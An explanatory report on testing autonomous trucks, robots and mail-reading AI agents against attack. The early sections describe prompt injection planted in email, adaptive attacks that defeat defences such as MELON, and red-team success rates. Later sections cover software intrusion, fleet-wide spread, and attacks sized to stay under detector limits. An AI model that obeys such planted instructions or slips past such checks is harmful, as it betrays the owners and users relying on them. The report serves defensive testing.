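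A defence called MELON is easier to defeat when the attacker knows how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the text it was reading probably caused the action, rather than the user's request. An automated attack given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When given full details of the defence, the attack found instructions that took effect only in the real run, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

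Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power and many tries, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take. A 95% success rate in their tests therefore doesn't mean that a single malicious email has a 95% chance of working. They also tested each defence separately, on whichever benchmarks suited it, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. But the results do show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who can adapt.

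Automated attacks are not enough either. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the language models often used to judge such tests can be fooled. For the delivery agent, testers should judge results by the state of the mailbox wherever they can, and read a sample of the other results themselves.

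*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger public competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios over a month. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks planted in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. For forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden statements, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An agent that resists attackers in direct conversation may therefore still be vulnerable to instructions planted in the data it reads, such as email.

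The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. One attempt was enough to cause a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. An average attacker would succeed less often, because these attacks had all already worked on at least one model. The organisers found little relation between a model's resistance and its size or general ability.

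Attacks also carried over from one model to another, especially between models from the same developer. This is a problem for an owner who uses one model to check another's work, because the same attack may succeed against both, as it might against two copies of the same sensor.

New competitions can keep the attacks current. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition that Dziemian and colleagues began in 2025 has run several more times in 2026. Its scenarios include theft of private data, destruction of data and unintended payments.

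### Many attempts on one agent

Sending the delivery agent a hundred emails costs an attacker almost nothing, and if nobody reads the inbox at night, the failed attempts go unnoticed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the formula used earlier for repeated attacks on the truck gives a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that at least one of the 100 succeeds.

Measured success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a test by Gray Swan, the security company that ran both competitions. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With independent attempts, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

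One likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of success in 10 of 100 scenarios, and no attempt ever works in the other 90. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in about 10% of them, whereas a 1% chance in every scenario would give about 63%. But if an owner's agent works in one of the ten vulnerable scenarios, an attacker who makes 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed. Testers should therefore report results for each scenario as well as the average, and measure success rates at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating them from the single-attempt rate.

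The owner can set the agent to stop reading mail from unknown senders after, say, three suspicious messages, which leaves an attacker fewer attempts to learn from. But this rule also gives an attacker an easy way to interrupt the agent's work, so it needs its own test.

### Laboratory figures from 2026

AI developers now publish some of these results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. The results vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's February 2026 card that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model used a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra protections around the model.

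Browser agents quickly became more resistant to attacks over the following months. In May, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic reports 3.70% without safeguards for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, presumably with safeguards on. An owner who runs the model in different software can't assume the same safeguards apply.

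Comparisons between companies are more reliable when all the models take the same test. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates within 15 attempts on a common benchmark: 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of those hidden in tools and other outside content.

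Models can rank differently on different tests. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the common benchmark, at 5.9% within 15 attempts, but better as a browser agent without safeguards, at 0.93%. Tests also use different attackers. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's system card for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. An owner can use system cards to choose which models to try, but still has to test the chosen model with the company's own tools, mail and instructions.

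### Limiting what the agent may do

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were all meant to make a model resist malicious text or to detect it. Another approach is to assume that some planted instructions will get through and to limit what they can achieve. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions one example, Microsoft's FIDES, which uses information-flow control. In such a design, software outside the language model tracks which data came from untrusted sources and blocks certain actions that those data could have influenced, so a planted instruction can't lift the block by persuading the model.

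The delivery agent could read everything and write its list freely. But after reading an email from outside the company, it would have to wait for a person's approval in the morning before sending messages, deleting anything or changing the truck's destination.

This makes the agent somewhat less useful, because many legitimate requests also arrive from outside. If the agent receives 200 emails a night and 30 are from customers who want to change a delivery address, the strict rule delays 15% of its work. A truck that leaves at 4 a.m. would go to the old addresses. The owner could instead let the agent switch between addresses already on a customer's file. If that covers 24 of the 30 changes, only 3% of the work waits, but an attacker could still send a load to the wrong one of a customer's warehouses.

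Restricting the agent to a list of permitted tools may also not prevent harmful uses of those tools. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work, such as marking an email as read, which an agent that sorts email needs to be able to do. A planted instruction could also put a wrong time in the delivery list without using any forbidden tool.

Testers should attack the rule as well as the model. The rule may fail, for example, when the agent saves a note after reading a malicious email and opens it the following night, because the software may treat the note as the company's own data. Testers also need to run the agent's ordinary tasks with and without the rule to measure how much the rule reduces the work completed.

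Similar limits for robots have their own drawbacks. Burbano and colleagues consider two simple defences: obeying only authenticated instructions, and preventing the model from reading text in its surroundings. Either could stop the truck from obeying a planted sign, but the truck would then also ignore a road worker's handwritten warning. They conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. Feng and colleagues point out that filters for harmful language can't make that judgement, because an instruction with no harmful words can still cause a dangerous movement. They recommend checking proposed actions against physical limits and adding runtime assurance to block unsafe commands.

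The truck's language model could be allowed to suggest a lower speed, a stop or a detour within the authorised area, but never to override the obstacle detector. A sign telling the truck to proceed could then not make it drive into a person the detector has found. A sign telling it to stop would still work, and forcing the truck to stop while it is out of contact was the highest-ranked attack on it. Testers should therefore put up a false stop notice at kilometre 40 with the radio off, and on other runs have a road worker hold up a genuine one. The truck should wait for the worker but not stay beside an unattended notice long enough for thieves to reach it.

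## Testing against intrusion into software, links and updates

A planted sign works only if the truck's software accepts it as genuine, but an intruder in that software can change how the truck responds to every sign without tampering with a sensor.

In *Intelligent Obstacle Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles Under Security Threats*, Tsai and Hariri changed a setting in the main computer of a one-tenth-scale model car so that its camera software mislabeled stop signs. The car drove past the signs, and no sensor raised an alarm because the sensors were working correctly.

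Their defence regularly calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, for the camera model, its settings and its scripts. If the hash doesn't match a stored value, the car switches to a backup copy. This raised the mission success rate from 0% to over 90%, although the researchers ran each condition only five times. The defence was reliable only up to a speed equivalent to about 65 km/h for a full-size vehicle, and just below that speed the car avoided the pedestrian in only one test. The truck drives at 60 km/h, so its owner would want many more tests near that limit. Testers should also attack the stored values and the checking program, because an intruder who can change either one can keep altered files from being detected.

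### Routes into the truck

Testers need a list of every way to get data or code into the truck, including routes that are open only at the depot.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the attacker could change | A first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link to the control room | A transmitter in range, or a control-room login | Commands and status reports | Send altered, repeated and outdated commands |
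| Internal vehicle network | Control of one component on the network | Messages to the brakes, steering and motor | Send messages in another component's name |
| Maintenance port | A few minutes beside the truck | Settings, logs and software | Try each port with the truck parked and running |
| Software and map updates | Access to the update server or the signing key | Anything that an update can replace | Offer an unsigned update, an altered one and an old one |
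| Supplier's component | Access to the supplier's systems | The component and whatever it can reach | Install a harmless test version and trace what it can reach |
| Other trucks in the fleet | Control of one truck | Any truck that accepts data from it | Connect a compromised truck to a clean one |

Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a new database of robot weaknesses, most of which attackers can exploit without touching the machine. In her example of an emergency fleet, Standard assumes that attackers have already stolen logins, so a test in which attackers start without access may be too easy to pass.

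The maintenance port is a bigger risk when the truck is out of contact than at the depot, where somebody would probably notice a stranger with a laptop. If thieves stop the truck at minute 30 with a cardboard obstacle, they have 37.5 minutes before the control room expects to hear from it. In that time they could alter the software and let the truck continue, and if they worked quickly it would arrive only slightly late.

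A digital signature lets an autonomous truck check who issued an update and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the update is harmless. An old update may have a valid signature and a known weakness. Testers should therefore also install a correctly signed update that contains a deliberate fault, such as a position error of ten metres, and see whether anything else in the truck limits the damage.

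### A cooperative search, then an attack

The US military tests for intrusion in two stages, according to the US Navy's operational test force (OPTEVFOR, 2025). In the first, the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, the developers give testers documents and logins, and the testers try to find as many weaknesses as possible. In the second, the adversarial assessment, a red team imitates a particular attacker while the system carries out a realistic mission.

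The cooperative stage comes first because a red team needs only one weakness to get in. Suppose the truck has 40 weaknesses. A red team that starts immediately might use one and leave the owner unaware of the other 39. If a cooperative search first finds 35 and the developers fix them, the red team has only five left to use, and the owner learns much more from whether it succeeds.

On a ship or in a control room, the adversarial stage also tests the defenders. Testers record when the crew noticed the intrusion, whom they told and what they did. The truck has no crew and can't reach anyone for 45 minutes. Standard allows for this case. She wants systems to report an attack to a responsible entity that "may be a non-person entity", and to let that entity limit the damage during the mission as well as afterwards. On the truck, this entity could be a separate monitoring computer. Testers would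 then record when the monitor received a report, whether the report was correct and what the monitor did.

The red team should keep its own timed log of its actions so that testers can compare it with data from the separate onboard recorder. The test has to start before the trip, since an intruder could get in at the depot on Monday and act on Thursday, 40 kilometres into the trip. After the truck regains contact, testers should check whether the control room learns of the intrusion, since the intruder may have altered the truck's own logs.

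If a red team spends its whole budget trying to break into the truck's systems and fails, the owner still doesn't know what an intruder could do once inside. In some runs, testers should therefore give the red team control of one component, such as the camera, and report those results separately. For example, reporting that the team failed to get in by radio in ten days, but got from the camera to the brakes in three hours, is more useful than reporting a single pass or fail.

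### Fuzzing for crashes and bad behaviour

Fuzzing automates part of the search for weaknesses. A program feeds the software large numbers of varied inputs, many of them malformed, and checks whether the software breaks a rule. The simplest rule is that the software must not crash. Crashes are easy to detect and often lead testers to memory errors that an intruder could exploit. Many fuzzers keep any input that makes the software run code it hadn't run before, then create new variations of that input.

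A robot can behave dangerously without its software crashing. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) classified 885 bugs from 80 robot software projects. Crashes made up 18% of the symptoms and hangs another 9%. Abnormal movements, such as a jittering arm, accounted for 9%, and conflicts and collisions for 4%. The bugs came from developers' public records, so any that nobody noticed are missing.

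A fuzzer for the truck should therefore run the driving software in a closed-loop simulation and check the truck's movement as well. One rule might be that the truck must stop within five seconds of a valid stop command. Braking from 60 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes 4.2 seconds. If one sequence of commands delays the stop to 4.4 seconds and another to 4.9, the fuzzer can concentrate on variations of the second, which is closer to breaking the rule.

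These checks are slow. A simulation that runs 20 times faster than real time needs 4.5 minutes for the truck's 90-minute trip, so one computer can run 320 trips a day. A fuzzer that tests only the message-reading code can try thousands of inputs a second. It makes sense to fuzz that code first and save the full simulation for inputs that the truck accepts.

The rules can also be wrong. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes SaFUZZ, a fuzzer that looks for failures when a small drone changes flight mode. SaFUZZ reported 11 faults in Drone Response, a drone control system. The researchers reviewed the logs with the system's lead architect and judged that seven were mode failures and one was a fault in PX4, the underlying open-source autopilot. The other three were false alarms, which the researchers fixed by correcting their rules for how PX4 should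 behave. Without the architect, they might have reported correct behaviour as a fault.

### 105 flaws in two drone autopilots

A fuzzer can detect violations only of rules that someone has written. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to work out what might go wrong in PX4 and ArduPilot, two widely used open-source autopilots with more than six million lines of code each.

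Their system first traces how each operator command affects the rest of the autopilot and collects the relevant code. One language-model agent reads this code and proposes a flaw. Other agents write a test for that flaw and run it in a simulator, and another agent checks whether the logs match the prediction. The researchers checked the results by hand and confirmed 105 previously unknown logic flaws. Some let a drone enter a restricted zone or continue a mission it should have interrupted.

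One flaw in PX4 appears when the operator changes the altitude of the drone's home position during a flight. The autopilot keeps steering towards the old target altitude but uses the new home altitude to check whether the drone has arrived, so the check fails and the drone circles the target indefinitely. An attentive operator would soon notice, but an unattended drone could circle until its battery ran low. In another flaw, two parts of PX4 fail to coordinate their use of a shared status variable, so the drone occasionally ignores a command to pause.

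These are counts of flaws, not of successful attacks. To exploit the altitude flaw, an intruder would need to be able to send commands to the drone, and an honest operator could trigger it by accident. The owner should fix it in either case.

In a preliminary test, Liang and colleagues gave four language models three tries each at finding the altitude flaw. GPT-5.4 found it every time when given only the relevant code. When given the complete source files, all four models missed it and instead reported simpler problems. A developer who gives a model an entire autopilot and gets no serious warnings therefore has little evidence that the autopilot is sound.

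### Code that waits

Fuzzers and red teams observe only what happens during the test. An intruder or a dishonest supplier can plant code that does nothing until a certain date, place or event. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, for example, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and another researcher planted code that ran when somebody pressed a particular button on the controller of a Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree. If nobody had pressed the button during a test, the robot would have seemed normal.

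Suppose malicious code in the truck is set to activate on a single day in the coming year, when the truck reaches kilometre 40 of its route. Ten days of trials on the real route during that year would have a 2.7% chance of triggering it. Trials on a closed range would have no chance, because the truck would never reach kilometre 40.

Testers can do much better in simulation, where they can set the clock to any date. Each simulated trip passes every point on the route, so 365 trips cover every combination of day and place. At 4.5 minutes each, these trips would take a little over 27 hours on one computer. Testers should also vary the load, the time since the last restart and the state of the radio link, because an attacker might choose those conditions too.

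This approach fails if the trigger is more elaborate. If the code waits for a message containing a particular 32-bit number, testers sending 1,000 messages a second would need 50 days to try all of the about 4.3 billion possibilities. With a 64-bit number, they would need more than 500 million years. The code might also detect a simulation by its timing and stay inactive.

Testers can compare the installed software with an approved copy, but this reveals only changes made after approval. Reviewers can look for code that reads the date or position without an obvious reason, though a skilled attacker will disguise it. Engineers can also limit what each component can do. If the camera software has no way to send a command to the brakes, malicious code hidden in it can't send one, whatever the date or position. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such a limit holds, so testers don't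 have to guess what would trigger the hidden code.

### What DARPA's programme proved

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme from 2012 to 2017. Its engineers used formal methods, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a design or program has a stated property. Unlike a test, such a proof covers every possible input within its assumptions.

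According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a red team in a demonstration for the programme used an unpatched flaw in a video camera to break into a quadcopter that did not have the new software. They then overwrote the encryption keys for its control link and flew it back to their own base.

Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, describe how they built more secure software for a quadcopter and for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Each aircraft had a mission computer, which handled outside communications and equipment such as the camera, and a separate flight computer. The engineers verified some parts of the software and not others:

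| Part | Quadcopter | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system of the mission computer | seL4, formally verified | seL4, formally verified |
| Operating system of the flight computer | eChronos, formally verified | VxWorks, a commercial system without such a proof |
| Control software | All flight-control functions rewritten in Ivory | Critical control and communication functions rewritten in Ivory |
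| Tool that assembled the software | Mostly unverified | Mostly unverified |

The unusually thorough proofs for seL4 show that its compiled code matches its specification and that it keeps other programs separate except where the design lets them communicate. A compromised camera program should therefore be unable to overwrite another program's encryption keys. The programming language Ivory prevents common memory errors, but writing a function in Ivory does not prove that the function flies the aircraft correctly.

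The engineers also used proofs to check the overall design, including the rules for which ground station may control the helicopter. These proofs assumed that each component met its own requirements, so the engineers had to establish that separately, in some cases by testing.

They considered VxWorks acceptable on the helicopter because its flight computer could communicate with the outside world only through the verified mission computer. If the truck's owner copies this arrangement, testers need to check every cable and radio on the finished truck, because a technician who plugs a diagnostic device directly into the driving computer would bypass the verified one.

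Cofer and colleagues also had to make assumptions about the attacker. They let an authorised user give any command, even one that would crash the aircraft, and saw no straightforward defence if an attacker took over that user's identity. They accepted that an attacker could always jam the radio, in which case the aircraft had to follow its lost-link procedure.

Even with the same proofs, the truck could still lose its load. A thief with a stolen control-room login could order the truck to stop just before it goes out of contact. A spoofed satellite signal could also send it off course, because proving that programs are separate does not show that their data are true.

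### What the red team found

Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering organisation, led the programme's red team, together with a security company and Oxford University. The team had the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and binaries. This was far more than most attackers would have, and it let the team spend its time on difficult weaknesses instead of working out how the aircraft were built.

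Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) reports that the red team found substantial vulnerabilities in every original vehicle. The programme ruled some out of scope, and the engineers used the others to decide what to secure. The red team tested the vehicles again at the end of each phase and passed on its findings. By the end, Draper considered the vehicles' security unprecedented against many important classes of attack, but vulnerabilities remained.

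Other accounts make stronger claims. In Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), Cofer says his team had proofs that its systems had no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the quadcopter's new software unhackable. Draper's account deserves more weight because Draper's job was to break in and it had full access to the designs. Even if a proof about seL4 is valid, an attacker can still get in through an unverified part of the system or by violating one of the proof's assumptions.

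Draper's team also used formal methods to look for attacks. A program that explores a model's possible states found a replay attack, in which an attacker records a valid message and resends it later. Testers had already found this attack by hand, so the result showed that the method could work, but not that it could replace testers. One of the programs the team proved correct only blinked a light, which suggests that such proofs take a lot of work.

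An owner doesn't have to verify a whole vehicle at once. Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale* compares retrofitting a system with this protection to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. DARPA (2025) says the tools are publicly available and that parts of the US government and industry have adopted them. The truck's developers could start by separating the radio and cameras from the driving computer. The red team could then take control of the camera program and try to reach the brakes. If the team succeeded, the developers would know that some part of the finished truck did not match the proof or its assumptions.

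### Satellites

Satellites are out of contact for long periods, and most cannot be retrieved. A satellite 400 km above the Earth completes an orbit in about 92 minutes, and a single ground station can communicate with it for at most about ten minutes on each pass. If an intruder acts just after a pass, the station's operators will learn nothing for at least 80 minutes. The gap is often much longer, because on many orbits the satellite does not come within range.

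The US Air Force and Space Force ran satellite hacking contests called Hack-A-Sat from 2020 to 2023. In the 2023 final, five teams competed using Moonlighter, a small satellite that the Aerospace Corporation had built for security exercises in orbit. Its designers isolated the computer that the teams attacked from the systems that kept the satellite operating, so that a successful attack would not end the exercise.

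A contest in orbit includes real communication gaps, which are easy to leave out of a laboratory test. But organisers have to set problems that teams can solve in the time available, so a team's success doesn't show how hard it would be to break into a working satellite. Moonlighter's most critical systems were also isolated to protect it, so the contest didn't test them.

The owner of a working satellite can test a duplicate on the ground, with the same computers and software, and cut its link for as long as the real gaps in contact last. Testers can safely try attacks on the duplicate that might destroy the original. They should also interrupt an update halfway through to check that the duplicate can restart by itself from an intact copy of its software, since a technician can't replace a satellite's damaged computer as they could a truck's.

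### Spread from one robot to another

An intruder who takes over one machine may be able to use the same weakness against the rest of the fleet. A 2025 study led by Víctor Mayoral-Vilches found a weakness in how Unitree's G1 humanoid robot sets up its Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. Piacente (2026) explains in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* that the robots also use fixed keys, so an attack on one unit can work on others.

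In August 2026, Laflamme published further flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of the same robot. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced them on four robots. An attacker within Bluetooth range who had the robot's key could gain full control of the computer that runs its motors and camera. Unitree's cloud service would give this key to users who did not own the robot. A compromised robot could then attack another one nearby without human help.

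Laflamme tested this spread on only two robots in one room. This shows that it can happen, but not how quickly it would move through a warehouse or whether it would continue among robots running different software versions.

Unitree fixed the cloud service in July 2026, so an attacker now needs access to the owner's account or a key obtained earlier. It is less clear whether owners have received the other fixes. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* says that Unitree has released initial updates, while The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes the fixed versions as unverified. An owner should install the available update and repeat the attack on a test robot before relying on the update.

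How fast an attack spreads through a fleet of trucks depends on how many others each compromised truck can infect before somebody stops it. Suppose 40 trucks park together, and each compromised truck infects two clean ones every night. If one truck is compromised at the start, three are compromised after the first night, nine after the second, 27 after the third and all 40 after the fourth. Staff who check the trucks only once a week will be too late to prevent this.

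Suppose an infected truck comes within range of three clean trucks before staff find and repair it, and has a 30% chance of infecting each. It infects 0.9 others on average, so the outbreak tends to die out. With four trucks in range, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak tends to grow. Parking the trucks further apart or giving each its own key could therefore keep an outbreak from growing.

Testers can measure these chances with several trucks in a radio-shielded building and a harmless program that only records its arrival on each truck. They should include trucks with old software and trucks that have been switched off for weeks. They should extract the keys from one truck and try them on all the others. If a key works on another truck, the owner should replace the keys across the whole fleet before sending any truck out alone.

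## Measuring how well the system detects an attack

Spoofed signals and altered software can both make the truck's data disagree with its real movement. On the unattended stretch, the truck relies on a detector, a program that checks this data and raises an alarm. Testers need to know how much damage an attacker can do without setting off the alarm, and how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong.

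Many detectors for vehicles use physical invariants, which Akowuah and Kong define as properties that always hold for a physical system. For example, a truck at 60 km/h moves 1.67 metres in a tenth of a second. If its position from satellite navigation changes by three metres in that time, either the position or the speed must be wrong.

### From a single threshold to a running total

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) divides detection into two steps. The detector first calculates the residual, which is the difference between a sensor reading and its predicted value. It then applies a statistical test to decide whether to raise an alarm.

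Suppose that ten times a second, the truck compares satellite navigation and odometry measurements of its movement since the last comparison. The residual *r* is the difference between the two measurements. Even without an attack, noise makes *r* vary, here with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

The simplest test is a single threshold. If the noise follows a normal distribution, it will exceed a threshold of 8.8 cm about once in 100,000 checks. But a false signal that adds 5 cm at every check stays below this threshold until noise pushes it over. On average that takes 3.6 seconds, by which time the position is wrong by 1.8 metres.

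A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects such an attack sooner because it adds up small disagreements:

*S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k* − 1) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

*S*(*k*) is the running total after check *k*, and *b* is an allowance for ordinary noise. The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit, then resets *S* to zero. Engineers set *b* slightly above the average size of *r* in normal driving, so that the total keeps falling back towards zero. The average here is 1.6 cm, so *b* could be 2 cm.

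With a limit of 20 cm, the same false signal adds 5 − 2 = 3 cm to the total at each check. The total reaches 21 cm at the seventh check, so the alarm goes off after 0.7 seconds, when the position is 35 cm wrong.

Urbina and colleagues compared the two tests in a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. Both tests detected a falsified pH reading, but only the cumulative sum detected an attack that kept an acid pump running while reporting that it was off. Most of the earlier detectors they reviewed used a single threshold. More recently, Tsai and colleagues also applied a fixed threshold to a score for how abnormally a small test car behaves.

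### False alarms on a 90-minute trip

Ten checks a second for 90 minutes make 54,000 checks. At one false alarm per 100,000 checks, the truck would average 0.54 false alarms per trip. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per trip is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^54,000, or about 42%. For the 45 minutes out of contact, the chance is about 24%.

An operator can deal with most false alarms by looking at the camera picture and carrying on. A truck without an operator has to either ignore the alarm, which makes the detector useless, or act on it. If it stops for every alarm, false alarms will stop it on nearly a quarter of its trips, in a place where nobody can help.

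Attacks are also likely to be rare. Suppose one trip in 1,000 involves an attack and the detector always catches it. Over 1,000 trips, the detector will raise false alarms on about 417 trips and catch one real attack. An owner who reads the logs will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

To keep the chance of a false alarm to 1% per trip, the detector must average no more than one false alarm in about 5.4 million checks, or 149 hours of driving. Testers can measure this rate on ordinary trips, which is much cheaper than staging attacks.

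Testers should count the trips with a false alarm as well as the alarms themselves, because false alarms often come in groups. For example, if a tunnel sets off ten in a row, an average of 0.54 false alarms per trip can come from only about 5% of trips. If those trips all use the same tunnel, the owner can fix the problem there.

The trips should also include the wear that builds up in service. A tyre with a radius of 50 cm that has lost 5 mm of rubber turns 1% more often per kilometre, so the odometry overstates the truck's movement by 1.7 cm at each check. With the noise from the example, the average size of *r* rises to 2.1 cm, above *b*. The running total then repeatedly reaches its limit, causing a false alarm every 10 to 20 seconds. The software could correct for wear by comparing odometry with satellite positions, but an attacker could corrupt that correction with false positions.

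### An attack that stays below the limit

An attacker who knows that *b* is 2 cm can add 2 cm at each check. Ignoring noise, the running total never rises, because 2 − 2 = 0. But the position shifts by 20 cm every second, which adds up to 1.8 metres after nine seconds and 540 metres after 45 minutes.

The attacker can do slightly better by using up the limit first. With a limit of 20 cm, she can add 22 cm at the first check and 2 cm at each later one, which adds up to two metres after nine seconds. Urbina and colleagues derive this attack and show that once the running total reaches its limit, the attacker can add only *b* per check. With a single threshold, she can add the full threshold at every check.

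Noise makes the attack harder for someone who transmits false signals from the roadside. If she cannot see the odometry readings, she has to keep to about 1.4 cm per check, or her signal and the noise together will gradually raise the total. An intruder in the truck's computer can read the odometry and choose each false position to match, so noise does not slow him down.

Engineers can reduce *b*, but not below the average noise of 1.6 cm. It is better to also check the accumulated disagreement, by comparing the total distance and direction travelled since a known point. Random errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out in this comparison, while the attacker's small shifts in one direction add up.

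However, odometry's own errors add up. If its estimate of direction is off by 0.3 degrees, its position drifts sideways by about 0.5% of the distance travelled. The truck might therefore allow a disagreement of 50 cm plus 0.5% of the distance travelled since the known point. At 60 km/h, this allowance grows by 8.3 cm a second. The attack that adds 20 cm a second now sets off the alarm after 4.3 seconds, when the position is 86 cm wrong.

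An attacker who adds 8 cm a second still goes undetected and needs about 22 seconds to shift the position by 1.8 metres. Over the 45 km out of contact, the allowance grows to about 225 metres. This is less than the 540 metres possible without the extra check, but enough to put the truck on the wrong road.

The truck can limit the allowance by regularly restarting the comparison from a new known point. If it confirms its position from a landmark every kilometre, the allowance never exceeds 5.5 metres. This check has to use a source that the attacker does not control, such as a lidar match to the map. An allowance of 5.5 metres is still wider than the lane, so the truck needs something like a comparison with the lane markings to stay in it. An attacker may also be able to wait until the lidar match is poor, as Shen and colleagues found with Apollo.

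### Damage against false alarms

Developers often report the share of attacks that a detector catches. This share depends heavily on the attacks they choose. If 95 of 100 test attacks suddenly shift the reported position by ten metres, almost any detector will score at least 95%.

In their own plant, Urbina and colleagues found that the cumulative sum detected every attack they first tried, a detection rate of 100%. They then assumed an attacker who knew the model, the test and the limit, and who adjusted the attack to stay undetected. The detection rate against such an attacker is zero for every detector, by definition, and neither this figure nor the 100% would help an owner choose between detectors.

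They therefore propose measuring two other quantities for each detector setting. One is the greatest damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time, and the other is the expected time between false alarms. The better detector allows less damage for the same time between false alarms.

In the plant, damage was measured as the change in the water's pH per minute. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the plant's filter membranes and pipes. An attacker could reach that level undetected in less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model of the process, but needed more than five when it used the most detailed non-linear model. The non-linear model gave the plant's operators at least two more minutes, though no model could stop the attacker indefinitely.

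The time between false alarms is also easier to interpret than a rate per check. One false alarm per 100,000 checks means one every 167 minutes for the truck, but one every 17 minutes for a detector that runs 100 checks a second.

The next table applies the measure to the truck's two simple detectors. It assumes independent, normally distributed noise and an attacker who can see the odometry and cancel out the noise. The limits for the cumulative sum are approximate.

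| | False alarm every 167 minutes (42% of trips) | False alarm every 149 hours (1% of trips) |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 8.8 cm | 10.4 cm |
| Undetected shift after 9 seconds | 7.9 metres | 9.4 metres |
| Limit for the cumulative sum | 20 cm | 29 cm |
| Undetected shift after 9 seconds | 2.0 metres | 2.1 metres |

The cumulative sum is much better at either setting. Raising its limit reduces false alarms and lets the attacker add only another 9 cm in total. The owner of an unattended truck should probably accept those 9 cm to avoid a false alarm on two trips out of five. Real residuals have more extreme values than a normal distribution, though, so testers will have to set the limits from recorded trips.

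Neither detector can keep the truck in its lane, where it has half a metre to spare on each side. But the table shows the error in the satellite position, and the truck's position filter may remove part of that error.

Urbina and colleagues found that the cumulative sum had a similar advantage in a water tank. They carried out 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, in which a false reading made the tank seem emptier than it was. With a single threshold, the attacker could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented an overflow with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues considered that rate tolerable, and it may be at a plant where someone can check the tank, but the truck's nearly identical rate of one every 167 minutes would affect 42% of its trips. The 170-minute figure is also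 rough, because eight hours of normal operation would include only about three false alarms at that rate.

They also studied recordings from a working water utility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. The cumulative sum again performed better. Predicting a signal from both its own past values and a closely related signal further reduced the damage an attacker could do, if the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

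The measure will make the detector look better than it is if the testers overlook the most damaging attack. It also can't show that the system is safe from an attacker who controls all the sensors and motors. Urbina and colleagues point out that such an attacker can make every reading match its prediction while steering the system anywhere.

### What the detectors predict

More accurate predictions make an attack harder to hide. Engineers have tried several ways to improve these predictions for drones and ground vehicles.

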